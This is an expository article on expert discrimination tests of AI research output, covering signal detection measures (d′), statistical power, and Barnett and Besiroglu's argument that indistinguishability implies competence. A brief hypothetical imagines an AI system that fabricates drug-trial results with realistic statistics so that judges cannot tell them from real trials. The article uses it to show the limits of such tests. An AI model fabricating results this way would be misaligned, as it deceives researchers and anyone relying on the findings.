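# Expert discrimination tests as a measure of AI research ability

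## What an expert discrimination test is and how to read its results

In an expert discrimination test, a specialist reads a research output, such as a paper, abstract, proposal, peer review or piece of code, and judges whether a human or an AI system made it. Researchers have run such tests since the early 1970s, and far more of them since large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) came into wide use. When specialists cannot tell the two apart, people often take this as a sign that AI can do the work as well as a human, and some forecasts of AI progress rely on that interpretation.

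The trial in *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, October 2026) has the usual form. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) each wrote new abstracts for 15 published urology studies, working from the body of each paper without its title, authors or journal. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read these 45 abstracts and the 15 originals. They labelled each one "human", "AI" or "unsure", said how confident they were, and scored its quality and credibility from 1 to 5. Excluding the few "unsure" answers, they labelled 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 37.6% of the human abstracts as AI. Hack and colleagues concluded that urologists could not reliably recognise AI-written abstracts.

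Humans designed and carried out all 15 studies, and the models only summarised them. Anything the urologists' difficulty shows about AI is therefore limited to writing abstracts.

### Origin, quality and acceptance

Discussions of these tests tend to conflate three questions: who made the work, how good it is, and whether a venue would accept it. An *origin judgement* is an answer to the first question. A *quality rating* is a score that a reader gives the work without having to say who made it. *Acceptance* is a decision that the work meets the standard of a particular journal, conference or funder, so it depends on that standard as well as on the work.

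Experts may recognise a document as AI-written and still rate it as highly as human work. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which four physicists read 32 one-page research proposals, 8 written by humans and 24 by AI, all based on project ideas from human experts. The physicists correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, but rated the quality of the two groups almost identically, at 3.51 and 3.52 out of 5. Someone who saw only the origin judgements would conclude that the AI had failed to match the human planners.

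The opposite pairing also occurs. Öztürk, Karahan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as author*, sent a manuscript that GPT-4o had written to 14 people with experience as reviewers or editors. Eleven of them did not realise that an AI had written it. Six of the 14 would nonetheless have rejected it at the editor's desk. The AI origin of the manuscript mostly escaped notice, and a good many of its readers still did not want to publish it. (The reviewers reported afterwards whether they had noticed, which is a weaker measure than asking for a verdict on each text.)

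### From Turing's game to expert judges

Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) describes a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. His benchmark was therefore the interrogator's error rate with a human impostor, which need not be 50%. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of answering correctly after five minutes, though 70% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

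Colby and Hilf (1972) introduced expert judges in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*. Their program simulated a paranoid patient. It scanned each of the interviewer's sentences for hostile or friendly patterns, adjusted three numbers representing fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a reply from prepared lists. Colby and Hilf mailed pairs of interview transcripts, one with a real patient and one with the program, to 100 psychiatrists and 100 computer scientists. Of those who replied, 21 of 41 psychiatrists and 32 of 67 computer scientists correctly told the patient from the program. Colby and Hilf counted this as a success for the simulation, but they also said the program would fail a stricter test in which people expert in both fields conducted the interviews themselves. In the draft chapter *Validation* (1973), Colby added that simply asking which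 one is the machine did little to help improve the model.

In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (2003) adapted Turing's imitation game to science. A judge questions a computer and a scientist in the judge's own field, and both humans are members of the US National Academies. The judge may pose problems and ask for explanations and theories, as with a colleague. The test covers three fields, and the computer passes if the judge in at least one of them cannot reliably identify it. This is much harder than most recent trials, in which the judge reads a finished document and cannot question its author. Feigenbaum also noted that a machine far above human level would be easy to identify, because it would offer sound theories that no human had yet reached. A judge who can tell the AI from the human has therefore not shown that the AI is worse.

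Such a test is useful to forecasters because research ability has no agreed score. Most benchmarks are sets of problems with known answers. As Liu and colleagues point out, they measure how well a model recovers existing knowledge and are weak evidence of how well it would do at the frontier. Open-ended research is usually judged by other experts, such as referees, editors or grant panels. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account of two long runs by AI agents, likewise relies partly on faults that expert reviewers found in the work. A discrimination test turns expert judgement into something countable. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed to bound the computing power needed to train a model to do a task so that a trained expert could not tell its behaviour from a human's over a long stretch. The related measure of k-performance,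 from *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, is roughly how much output a judge must see before telling the difference.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Most reports of these trials lead with the percentage of correct answers, which depends heavily on the mix of AI and human texts. In *The role of large language models in the writing of surgical reviews*, three liver surgeons judged 14 short articles, ten by AI and four by humans, and were right 78.57% of the time. Someone who always answered "AI" would have scored 71%. In the urology trial, three quarters of the abstracts were AI-written, so the same strategy would have scored 75%, while the urologists scored about 53%.

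Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people distinguish a signal from noise, avoids this problem by using two separate rates. The *hit rate* is the share of AI outputs that the judge calls AI. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of human outputs that the judge calls AI. Some papers, including *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Neither rate means much alone, because a judge who calls every output AI has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

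The theory assumes that each text leaves the judge with some impression of how AI-like it is. Impressions of human texts form one bell curve and impressions of AI texts form another, with the same spread. The judge answers "AI" whenever the impression passes some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

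d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the judge does not distinguish between the two kinds of text. *Response bias* is the judge's tendency to favour one answer whatever the text, and it corresponds to the position of the threshold. A common measure of it is minus half the sum of the two z-scores, which is positive for a judge who leans towards "human".

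A hypothetical judge who calls everything human would score 50% on a set that is half human and half AI, entirely because of response bias. The judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero. Because z(0) is minus infinity, analysts first raise both rates slightly above zero. The two z-scores are then equal, so d′ is 0.

Another hypothetical judge has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. On a balanced set, the judge's accuracy is 60%, and d′ is 0.25 − (−0.25), or about 0.5. If the judge became more suspicious, the hit rate might rise to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 63%. Accuracy would fall to 58.5%, but d′ would stay at about 0.5 because only the judge's threshold had changed.

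The same arithmetic works on the two real panels. The accuracy column gives human and AI texts equal weight.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy, equal weight | d′ | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: calls everything human | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | Entirely "human" |
| Invented: 60% hits, 40% false alarms | 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 | None |
| Urologists, Hack and colleagues | 49.3% | 37.6% | 55.9% | 0.3 | Slightly "human" |
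| Physicists, Liu and colleagues | 79% | 28% | 75.5% | 1.4 | Slightly "AI" |

The urologists showed some sign of telling AI abstracts from human ones. They labelled 49.3% of the AI abstracts as AI, which looks like chance on its own, but they gave human abstracts that label less often, by about 12 percentage points. The separation varied by model. Against the same false-alarm rate, d′ was about 0.5 for the GPT-5.5 abstracts, 0.3 for Gemini's and less than 0.1 for Claude's. The main significance test that Hack and colleagues report (p = 0.011) compares accuracy on human abstracts with accuracy on AI abstracts. A difference there reflects a leaning towards answering "human" and doesn't show whether the urologists could tell the two apart.

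Pooling answers from judges with different thresholds tends to shrink d′, so pooled figures like these need some caution. With enough answers from each judge, researchers can compute d′ for each one and average the results. A judge's threshold shifts with what the judge expects, including the expected base rate, which is the share of AI-made outputs in the pile.

### Why "not significantly above chance" is not "at chance"

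The claim that experts "cannot tell" usually rests on a significance test, which measures how surprising the result would be if every judge were guessing. An unsurprising result is compatible with guessing, but it may also be compatible with a wide range of other accuracy rates. In the trial of Colby and Hilf, 21 of 41 psychiatrists were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 66%. The trial therefore could not rule out that psychiatrists in general would be right almost two times in three.

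*Statistical power* is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 41 answers, a true accuracy of 60% would reach significance only about one time in five. To find how many answers would be enough, suppose the trial should have 80% power to tell 60% from 50%, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent judgements is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

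where 1.96 and 0.84 are the z-scores that go with the 5% level and the 80% power. Smaller effects cost far more. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 780 judgements.

Two results with similar percentages show how much sample size matters. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw pairs of texts, one by a writer who had been warned about AI detection and one by a writer who had not, and picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54.13% of the time. Over 1,999 judgements, treated as independent, that gave p = 0.000243. This study compares two groups of writers, so it does not measure how well people separate human from AI text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 detection studies, lists a trial by Jain in which 20 oral and facial surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time. Taking the 20 surgeons as the sample size, as Ramos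 does, gives an interval of about 33% to 73%, which is too wide to show whether they did better than chance.

Independence is hard to achieve because answers from the same judge reflect that judge's habits, and answers about the same text reflect its quirks. One answer can also directly affect another. One physicist in the study by Liu and colleagues guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". A standard correction multiplies the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per judge and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same judge. With 20 answers per judge and a correlation of only 0.05, the requirement rises from 194 judgements to about 378, or from ten judges to 19.

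Ramos overcorrected by using the number of raters as the sample size for every study, however many texts each rater had judged. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet this method gives them an interval that extends below 50%. Only 8 of the review's 34 estimates are clearly above chance when calculated this way, but that doesn't show that the other raters were guessing. Hack and colleagues used a sounder method, a statistical model that gives each reader and each abstract its own baseline, but removing one reader still changed which results were significant. With all eight readers, only Claude's abstracts differed significantly from the human ones in how often readers classified them correctly. Without that reader, GPT-5.5's and Gemini's did too.

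Showing that experts perform at or near chance requires an *equivalence test*. The researcher names a margin, a range of results so close to chance that the difference would not matter, then tests whether the data exclude everything outside it. Usually this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. A small trial will not pass, because its interval will be too wide. If the judges are guessing, a study needs about 215 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy lies between 40% and 60%, and about 860 for a margin of 45% to 55%. The 1972 results for psychiatrists would not have passed even with the wider margin.

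The choice of measure also matters in an equivalence test. The invented judge who calls everything human would pass a test based on accuracy, and so would a panel that was heavily biased towards "human" but could separate the texts a little. Testing the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, or d′ itself, keeps that bias from hiding a real difference, though a judge who has not read the texts will still score zero.

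## The argument that indistinguishable output implies competence

Barnett and Besiroglu made the most explicit case for treating a judge's failure to discriminate as a sign of ability. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that "indistinguishability implies competence". Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* applies this assumption to mathematics papers. Suppose an AI system writes papers that look like mathematicians' papers but is worse at mathematics than they are. Some of its proofs will fail where theirs would have held, or its definitions will prove useless. A judge who knew about these weaknesses could use them to identify its papers. If no judge can do so, the system must lack these weaknesses and be at least as competent as the mathematicians.

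A competent system's output need not be indistinguishable from an expert's, as Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate with programs that play the board game Go very well but not like humans. Imitating experts perfectly is one route to competence, and others may need less computing power. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat the computing power needed to train a near-perfect imitator as an upper bound on what a competent system would need. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* describes it as a soft upper bound because it depends on the values assumed for some very uncertain quantities.

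The argument is about what any possible judge could do, but every actual test uses a particular judge. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*. In their framework, one agent passes as another relative to a chosen judge. They also define a strict version, in which the imitator's outputs must have almost the same probabilities as the target's in every context. They conclude that there is no good way to test this version because the number of contexts can be infinite. Barnett and Besiroglu address the problem by working out how a perfect judge would perform and then correcting for human limitations.

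### From training loss to evidence per token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of an English word. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. During training, developers show the model human text and adjust it so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. They track progress with the *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. The loss has two parts:

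H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's distribution. H(p) is the entropy of human text, or how unpredictable it is even to a reader who knows p exactly, and no model can get below it. D(p‖q) is the *KL divergence*, the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones:

D(p‖q) = average over human text of ln(p(x) / q(x))

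The ratio p(x)/q(x) is how many times more likely a human was to write x than the model was. Its logarithm is the evidence that a human wrote x, measured in *nats*, and one nat multiplies the odds of human authorship by about 2.7. The KL divergence is therefore the average evidence per token that a judge could use to recognise human text. If it is zero, the two distributions are identical and the text provides no evidence of who wrote it.

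Varshney, Keskar and Socher had already derived a closely related result in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020). At a fixed false-alarm rate, a detector's chance of missing AI text falls roughly as e^(−nD), where n is the number of tokens and D is the divergence per token. Models with lower loss therefore produce text that is harder to detect.

Barnett and Besiroglu added a link to computing power. In 2022 a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula, known as the Chinchilla scaling law, that predicts the loss from a model's size and the amount of its training data. The formula has a constant term, which Barnett and Besiroglu interpret as the entropy of human text, and two terms that shrink as models and datasets grow. On this interpretation, the sum of the two shrinking terms is an estimate of the KL divergence. The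 sum never reaches zero, so they needed a way to decide when it was small enough.

### The ideal discriminator

Their answer begins with an *ideal discriminator*, a hypothetical judge who knows both p and q and uses all the evidence in the text. This judge follows the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The judge starts with even odds and reads one token at a time, adding evidence for "human" to a running total and subtracting evidence for "AI". The judge stops after reaching a chosen level of confidence in either answer. For 90% confidence, the odds must be 9 to 1, which corresponds to a total of ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, in either direction.

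The average number of tokens follows from two facts. The judge will be right about 90% of the time, so the total at the stopping point points the right way by ln 9 in nine cases out of ten and the wrong way by ln 9 in the tenth. On average it is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. Wald also proved that this average equals the expected number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. Dividing gives

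expected tokens ≈ 0.8 × ln 9 / D

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives a general version of this formula and uses it to calculate how much text is needed to tell which of two models predicts human writing better. If D is 0.01 nats per token, the ideal discriminator needs 1.76 / 0.01, or about 176 tokens, which is roughly 130 words and shorter than many abstracts. For 99% confidence, it needs about 450 tokens. In either case, halving the divergence doubles the amount of text needed.

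This expected amount of text is the model's k-performance relative to the ideal discriminator. Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance for any judge and any kind of output. In their chess example, a model has a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Most games end well before 250 moves, so a grandmaster could rarely identify the model within one game. Barnett and Besiroglu would therefore expect the model to play about as well as a grandmaster or better.

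For research, the natural counterpart of a chess game is a paper. Epoch AI estimates the average paper at 5,600 tokens, based on a length of 8.4 pages and an assumed 500 words per page. One paper may not be long enough. *Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' explanation of the Direct Approach, raises the possibility that a system should have to fool the judge over a larger body of work. Epoch AI's staff were very unsure about the required k-performance, and the 80% interval from their internal poll runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

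The training loss does not directly give the quantity that k-performance depends on. Developers measure the loss on human text, so it gives the evidence per token when a human is the author. k-performance concerns text by the model, for which the relevant quantity is D(q‖p), with the two distributions swapped. The two divergences are nearly equal when the distributions are very similar in every respect, but otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, a model might write exactly like a human except that, once in every hundred tokens, it produces something no human would write. The divergence measured by the loss is still about 0.01 nats. But when the ideal discriminator reads the model's own text, one such token is enough to identify the author, so it reaches a verdict after about 89 tokens on average instead of 176.

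Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raised this kind of case as an objection to the assumption that a judge's confidence will be close to the threshold when the judge stops. A rare but obvious giveaway takes that confidence far past the threshold. Sempere did not expect the assumption to cause much error, and in this example it is off by only a factor of two.

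### Human judges and the slowdown factor

No human knows the exact probability of every token, so Barnett and Besiroglu introduce a *slowdown factor*. They assume that a human judge updates in the same direction as the ideal discriminator but by less:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(Bayes factor) / slowdown

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two probabilities of the text. They also describe a judge who gives full weight to a small fraction of the evidence and overlooks the rest. They consider the two descriptions interchangeable because a judge who divides every update by 50 learns as much per token, on average, as one who attends to one token in fifty. They then multiply the ideal discriminator's k-performance by the slowdown.

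The two judges behave quite differently. The table compares them at 0.01 nats per token, with each judge stopping once they feel 90% confident. It also includes a judge who misreads evidence, which Sempere thought might describe humans better.

| Judge | Average tokens read | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal discriminator | 176 | 90% |
| Attends to one token in fifty | 8,800 | 90% |
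| Sees everything but shrinks each update fifty-fold | 11,000 | Almost 100% |
| Reads 49% of the evidence backwards | 240 | 51% |

The inattentive judge needs fifty times as much text as the ideal discriminator, or roughly the length of a manuscript. This judge's confidence is justified because 90% of the verdicts are right.

The judge who shrinks each update doesn't stop until the real evidence reaches 50 × ln 9, or about 110 nats. At 0.01 nats per token, that takes about 11,000 tokens. By then the true odds are more than 10^47 to 1, so the judge is almost never wrong, yet reports being only 90% sure.

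Sempere's main objection to the slowdown factor is that judges could notice it and correct for it. After a few dozen texts with feedback, underconfident judges would see that their "90%" verdicts were always right. They could then decide on less evidence, and a judge who corrected fully would need only 176 tokens. An inattentive judge who decided on less evidence would only make more mistakes. That judge is missing some of the evidence in the text and would have to learn what else to look for. A slowdown that persists after practice is therefore more likely to come from inattention than from the underconfident updating in the formula.

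The judge in the last row has the opposite fault. With 49% of the evidence pointing the wrong way and 51% pointing the right way, the net evidence per token is again one fiftieth of the ideal, but the judge treats all of it as reliable. The running total reaches one threshold or the other almost at random after about 240 tokens, so this judge decides quickly and confidently but is right about half the time. Experts who rely on false beliefs about what AI writing looks like would behave somewhat like this, and a single slowdown factor can't describe them.

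Epoch AI's staff put the median slowdown at about 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290, and acknowledged that they had no reliable data on it. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure it. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure of its origin, with rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The researchers would compare the volunteers' reading lengths with those of an ideal discriminator, using models whose KL divergence they could estimate. They would also check whether the slowdown stays the same across kinds of text, as the method assumes. Rewarding accurate confidence is sensible because it would push underconfident and overconfident volunteers to correct themselves.

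### How real tests differ from the ideal one

The argument would be very persuasive if a perfect judge compared random samples of everything a system produced with the work of excellent researchers. Actual expert discrimination tests differ from this in several ways, each of which makes it easier for an incompetent system to pass.

Weak judges are the best-documented problem. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish a *failure of encoding*, where the text contains no information about its origin, from a *failure of readout*, where the judge misses information that is there. They collected humans' and GPT models' short answers to stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. Judges then saw one human answer and one AI answer to the same story, and had to pick out either the AI's or the human's.

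When the AI answers came from GPT-5, human judges had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.77 in picking out the AI answer and 0.27 in picking out the human one. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation was right 92.5% of the time. With answers from the older GPT-4, human judges had scored 1.36 and 1.10, and the statistical model had been right 98.3% of the time. Human sensitivity fell steeply between the two generations, but the text still contained most of the information needed to tell AI answers from human ones. The human results alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how closely AI answers had come to resemble human ones.

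These were short answers about stories, not research, so the figures don't apply to expert judges. But the experiment shows that a low human d′ can be mostly a failure of readout, whereas the argument from indistinguishability depends on a failure of encoding. It also shows why distinguishable output doesn't imply incompetence, since the dense punctuation and lack of typing errors that identified GPT-5 have little to do with how well it understood the stories.

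Judges in a specialist field may also rely on cues that a model can learn to reproduce without the underlying skill. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), on a Turing test in Finland, attributes results partly to the prompt, the judges' familiarity with AI and the "markers of expertise" that the human participants share. A physicist may recognise another by how they phrase an approximation, but a model trained on physics papers can learn that phrasing from the many examples in them.

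Better judges could still miss differences in competence, because a finished text doesn't always show how its author produced it. Suppose two systems write reports of drug trials. One runs the trials and reports the results, while the other makes up results with the same averages, spread and occasional oddities as real ones. Over many reports, the two sets of text could have exactly the same distribution. Even the ideal discriminator would then do no better than chance, although only one system can run a trial. A judge could tell them apart only by comparing the reports with something outside the text, such as the raw data or a repeat of the trial.

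The argument is limited because defects in a system's competence reveal the system only if they change the outputs the judge sees. Varshney and colleagues noticed a related gap in their own theory, since they could not say how to include knowledge of whether a text is factually correct. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) concludes more broadly that, because very different systems can produce the same outputs, good output is only part of the evidence needed to attribute a competence.

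Humans often contribute some of the ability that a test appears to measure. If a system has a one in twenty chance of writing a sound paper on each attempt, it has about a 64% chance of writing at least one in twenty attempts. A researcher who generates twenty papers and submits the best will therefore often submit a sound one, but only by using their own judgement to pick it out. The judge sees only that paper and cannot know about the other nineteen. Humans can also contribute the ideas. In the physics trial by Liu and colleagues, human experts supplied the project ideas, so the trial did not test whether the models could have thought of them.

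In the extreme case, a system can produce indistinguishable output by copying. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes an "echo test", in which one system sends a message and another passes by returning something that the sender can't tell from the original. A system that only copies its input always passes, but its success is no evidence of competence. Likewise, a research system could reword an existing paper, and a judge who didn't know the original couldn't distinguish the result from human research, because a human did the research.

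The choice of human work for comparison also matters. Output that is indistinguishable from the work of average doctoral students shows at most the ability of average doctoral students. If AI wrote some of the supposedly human work, the test becomes easier to pass even though the system is no better. For example, a judge with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of about 1.7. If AI wrote 30% of the texts in the human pile, the judge's apparent false-alarm rate rises to 38% and the apparent d′ falls to about 1.1.

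Finally, most of the value of research may lie in a small share of it. Suppose that one human paper in a hundred contains a major advance, and that a model reproduces the other 99 kinds perfectly but never produces the hundredth. Judging single papers from an equal mixture of human and AI work, even a perfect judge would be right only 50.5% of the time. Each ordinary paper from the model is very slight evidence that its author is not human, and the judge would have to read about 219 of them to become 90% confident. By a one-paper standard, the model is indistinguishable from human scientists, yet it lacks the ability to make major advances. Requiring a much longer k-performance would reveal the difference, but a panel of experts is unlikely to read 219 papers for one verdict.

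### Ergodicity and the quality of the training data

The stopping-time formula was derived for independent samples, but the words in a text depend on one another. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore model language as a *stationary ergodic process*. "Stationary" means that the statistical rules are the same throughout, and "ergodic" means that one sufficiently long sample reveals all of them. Under these conditions, the average evidence per token approaches a fixed value as the text gets longer, so the formula still holds approximately for long texts.

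They concede that natural language does not meet these conditions, since a word can depend on others arbitrarily far back, but defend the assumption as a common and useful approximation. Sempere also thought it reasonable, but cautioned that texts containing new scientific discoveries might break it. He also found it unclear what range of texts the assumption should cover, since models can't train on papers that haven't been written yet.

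For research papers, the approximation is weakest in the cases that matter most, because the evidence in a paper is unevenly spread. A long proof may be sound except for one false step, and a judge who overlooks that step may find nothing else wrong. The average evidence per token is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular judge will catch the error in a particular paper.

A separate objection is that the scaling law comes from models that DeepMind's team trained on general internet text, and research is a tiny part of that text. Suppose that research makes up 2% of a model's training text, and that the model's divergence from human writing is 0.2 nats per token on research and 0.006 on everything else. The overall average is still about 0.01, which suggests that the ideal discriminator needs 176 tokens. On research papers alone, it would need about nine. Gundlach and colleagues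 similarly observe in a footnote that focusing on specialised knowledge would reduce the number of tokens needed. They add that very small differences in loss can accompany large differences in capability. For example, few tokens in a large collection of text depend on arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

Epoch AI replies that scaling laws look similar across many kinds of data. The coefficients differ considerably, but the exponents, which determine how quickly the loss falls as computing power grows, are much the same. On this view, internet text gives roughly the right trend with the wrong starting point, and a forecaster can correct for it by adding, for example, two orders of magnitude to the computing requirement. This is a fair answer if the exponents for scientific writing are also similar. However, the size of the correction is a guess, and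 Convergence Analysis still lists the step from internet text to scientific text among the method's open questions.

The worry that imitation only measures a model's ability to restate what is already known also has a broader reply. Epoch AI sees the main difficulty in automating intellectual work as getting a machine to "think reliably over long sequences", meaning that it reasons coherently and reaches true and relevant conclusions. If that is right, a model that can sustain a convincing argument for the length of a paper has solved most of the problem, whether or not it has matched every feature of human writing. This reply depends heavily on what the human papers contain, as the case of the model that never produces a major advance shows.

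### Models trained with reinforcement learning

The Direct Approach describes models that learn to predict human text. Developers now train many models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a goal, such as a correct answer or working code, whether or not a human would have written them. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this training, like training on AI-generated data, could greatly change the distribution a model learns. They are uncertain whether their analysis, which uses Barnett and Besiroglu's assumptions, applies to such models.

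After reinforcement learning, the loss from the original training describes an earlier version of the model. Developers could measure the new version's loss on human text to see how far its distribution is from the human one, but a lower loss would no longer indicate greater competence. A model that has learned to write unusually thorough proofs may predict human proofs less well than before. In that case, its divergence has increased and its k-performance has probably fallen, even though it has become better at mathematics.

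Training loss is even less informative for an AI scientist system, which is software that uses language models to propose ideas, run experiments and write papers with little or no human help. The final paper depends on many separate model outputs, experimental results and decisions about which drafts to discard, so no model's training loss gives the probability of that paper. The only practical way to find the system's k-performance is to show its papers to judges.

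The upper bound still holds in a limited form. If training an imitator with a certain amount of computing power would produce a competent system, developers have that option even if they choose another method. But estimating that amount requires extending the scaling law far beyond the models used to fit it, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the law looks accurate for small models but fails at very large scales.

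### How much a pass should change one's mind

If the argument held without exception, no incompetent system could pass and a single pass would prove competence. In practice, some incompetent systems will pass and some competent ones will fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, the way it shows itself on a particular occasion. Success on one test does not establish the capacity and failure does not rule it out. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

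odds of competence after a pass = odds before × (share of competent systems that pass / share of incompetent systems that pass)

Suppose 90% of competent systems would pass a test, and 60% of incompetent ones would too, because the judges see only short, finished texts that a human has selected. A pass multiplies the odds of competence by 90/60, or 1.5. Someone who started with a 50% estimate of competence should raise it to 60%, and someone who started at 20% should raise it to about 27%. A failure would be stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 10/40, or 0.25, and would lower the 50% estimate to 20%.

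The share of competent systems that pass also matters, since very capable ones may be easy to recognise. If only half of competent systems passed and 60% of incompetent ones still did, a pass would slightly lower the odds of competence.

Repeating the test adds little evidence if a system passes for the same reason each time. If each pass multiplies the odds that a system is competent by 1.5, five independent passes would multiply them by about 7.6. But a system that passes because the judges never see its data will probably pass all five tests for that reason. Adding more judges of the same kind makes it clearer whether the system passes, but doesn't show how often an incompetent system would pass. Giving the judges the code and data could make a pass stronger evidence. If it cut the pass rate of incompetent systems from 60% to 10% and left the rate for competent systems at 90%, a pass would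 multiply the odds by nine, enough to raise an estimated 50% chance of competence to 90%.

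## Experiments on telling AI-written papers, abstracts and proposals from human ones

In experiments on research texts, some panels of experts hardly beat guessing, while a few judges made no mistakes. The review by Ramos is the broadest survey of such work, though it also covers images and voices. Ramos searched one database, Scopus, for studies published in 2025 and 2026 and got 22,541 records, sorted by relevance. Ramos read titles and abstracts from the top of the list and stopped after 1,200 because the last hundred had contained nothing eligible. Forty-four studies looked suitable, and 30 remained after a full reading. To be included, a study had to contain enough data to work out the share of correct answers and the number of judges.

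Ramos did not combine the 30 studies into a single estimate because their designs, materials, participants and measures differed too much. Most studies also reported only one percentage for the whole panel, so a reader can't tell whether every judge was mediocre or a few were good and many guessed.

Ramos also counted the researchers' own conclusions. In 17 studies, with 2,285 participants, the researchers doubted that people could detect AI content better than chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could. These conclusions are a poor guide to how well people did. The highest accuracy among the 17 studies was 67%, in a trial where six people judged training plans for runners, while the lowest among the six was 61%, in a trial where 250 people judged pictures of faces. The lowest figure among the 17, 28%, is the chance that a language instructor recognised a machine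 translation. It leaves out the instructors' verdicts on human translations, so it is not an accuracy rate in the usual sense.

The figure closest to research is Ramos's average accuracy of 58% across seven studies of texts that readers use to judge an author's competence, such as application statements, essays and manuscripts. The average is weighted by the number of judges, 178 in all. Sixty were trainee teachers who read essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils and were right 49.9% of the time, and 63 were university lecturers who read excerpts resembling student theses. Only 28 read research manuscripts or abstracts, so the average mostly reflects how well people tell AI-written student work from human-written student work.

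### Panels that did little better than guessing

Researchers began running blinded trials with scientific abstracts soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Gao and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known early trial in *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*. It is now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

Stadler, Sudah and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of ChatGPT-Generated Abstracts Within Shoulder and Elbow Surgery*, used a similar design. They randomly selected 25 articles published in high-impact journals in 2023 and used ChatGPT to write imitation abstracts. Eight experienced peer reviewers in the field judged which abstracts were original. Stadler and colleagues compared the reviewers' performance with that of a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and concluded that the reviewers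 had difficulty telling the abstracts apart. Ramos places the trial in a group of seven with accuracy rates from 54% to 78%. For unbiased judges and a balanced set of texts, these rates correspond to a d′ of 0.2 and 1.5, so "difficulty" can describe anything from near-chance performance to a considerable ability to distinguish the texts.

Jain's 20 surgeons, who read whole manuscripts rather than abstracts, were right 54% of the time. ChatGPT-4 had written the AI manuscripts, and Ramos lists the trial among those whose judges often thought the AI documents were better. An accuracy of 54% implies a d′ of 0.2 if the surgeons were unbiased, but their ability could be greater if they favored one answer. For example, surgeons who labeled 10% of the AI manuscripts and 2% of the human ones as AI would also be right 54% of the time, with a d′ of about 0.8.

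In Fiedler and Döpke's *Do humans identify AI-generated text better than machines?* (2025), 63 lecturers identified 57% of the AI excerpts and 64% of the human ones, so the false-alarm rate was 36% and d′ was about 0.5. Detectors also did only slightly better than chance. Ramos counts this among the 17 doubtful studies, and counting one answer per lecturer does give an interval of about 48% to 72% for their average accuracy, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. If each lecturer had judged four excerpts independently, the interval would be about 54% to 66%, which excludes guessing.

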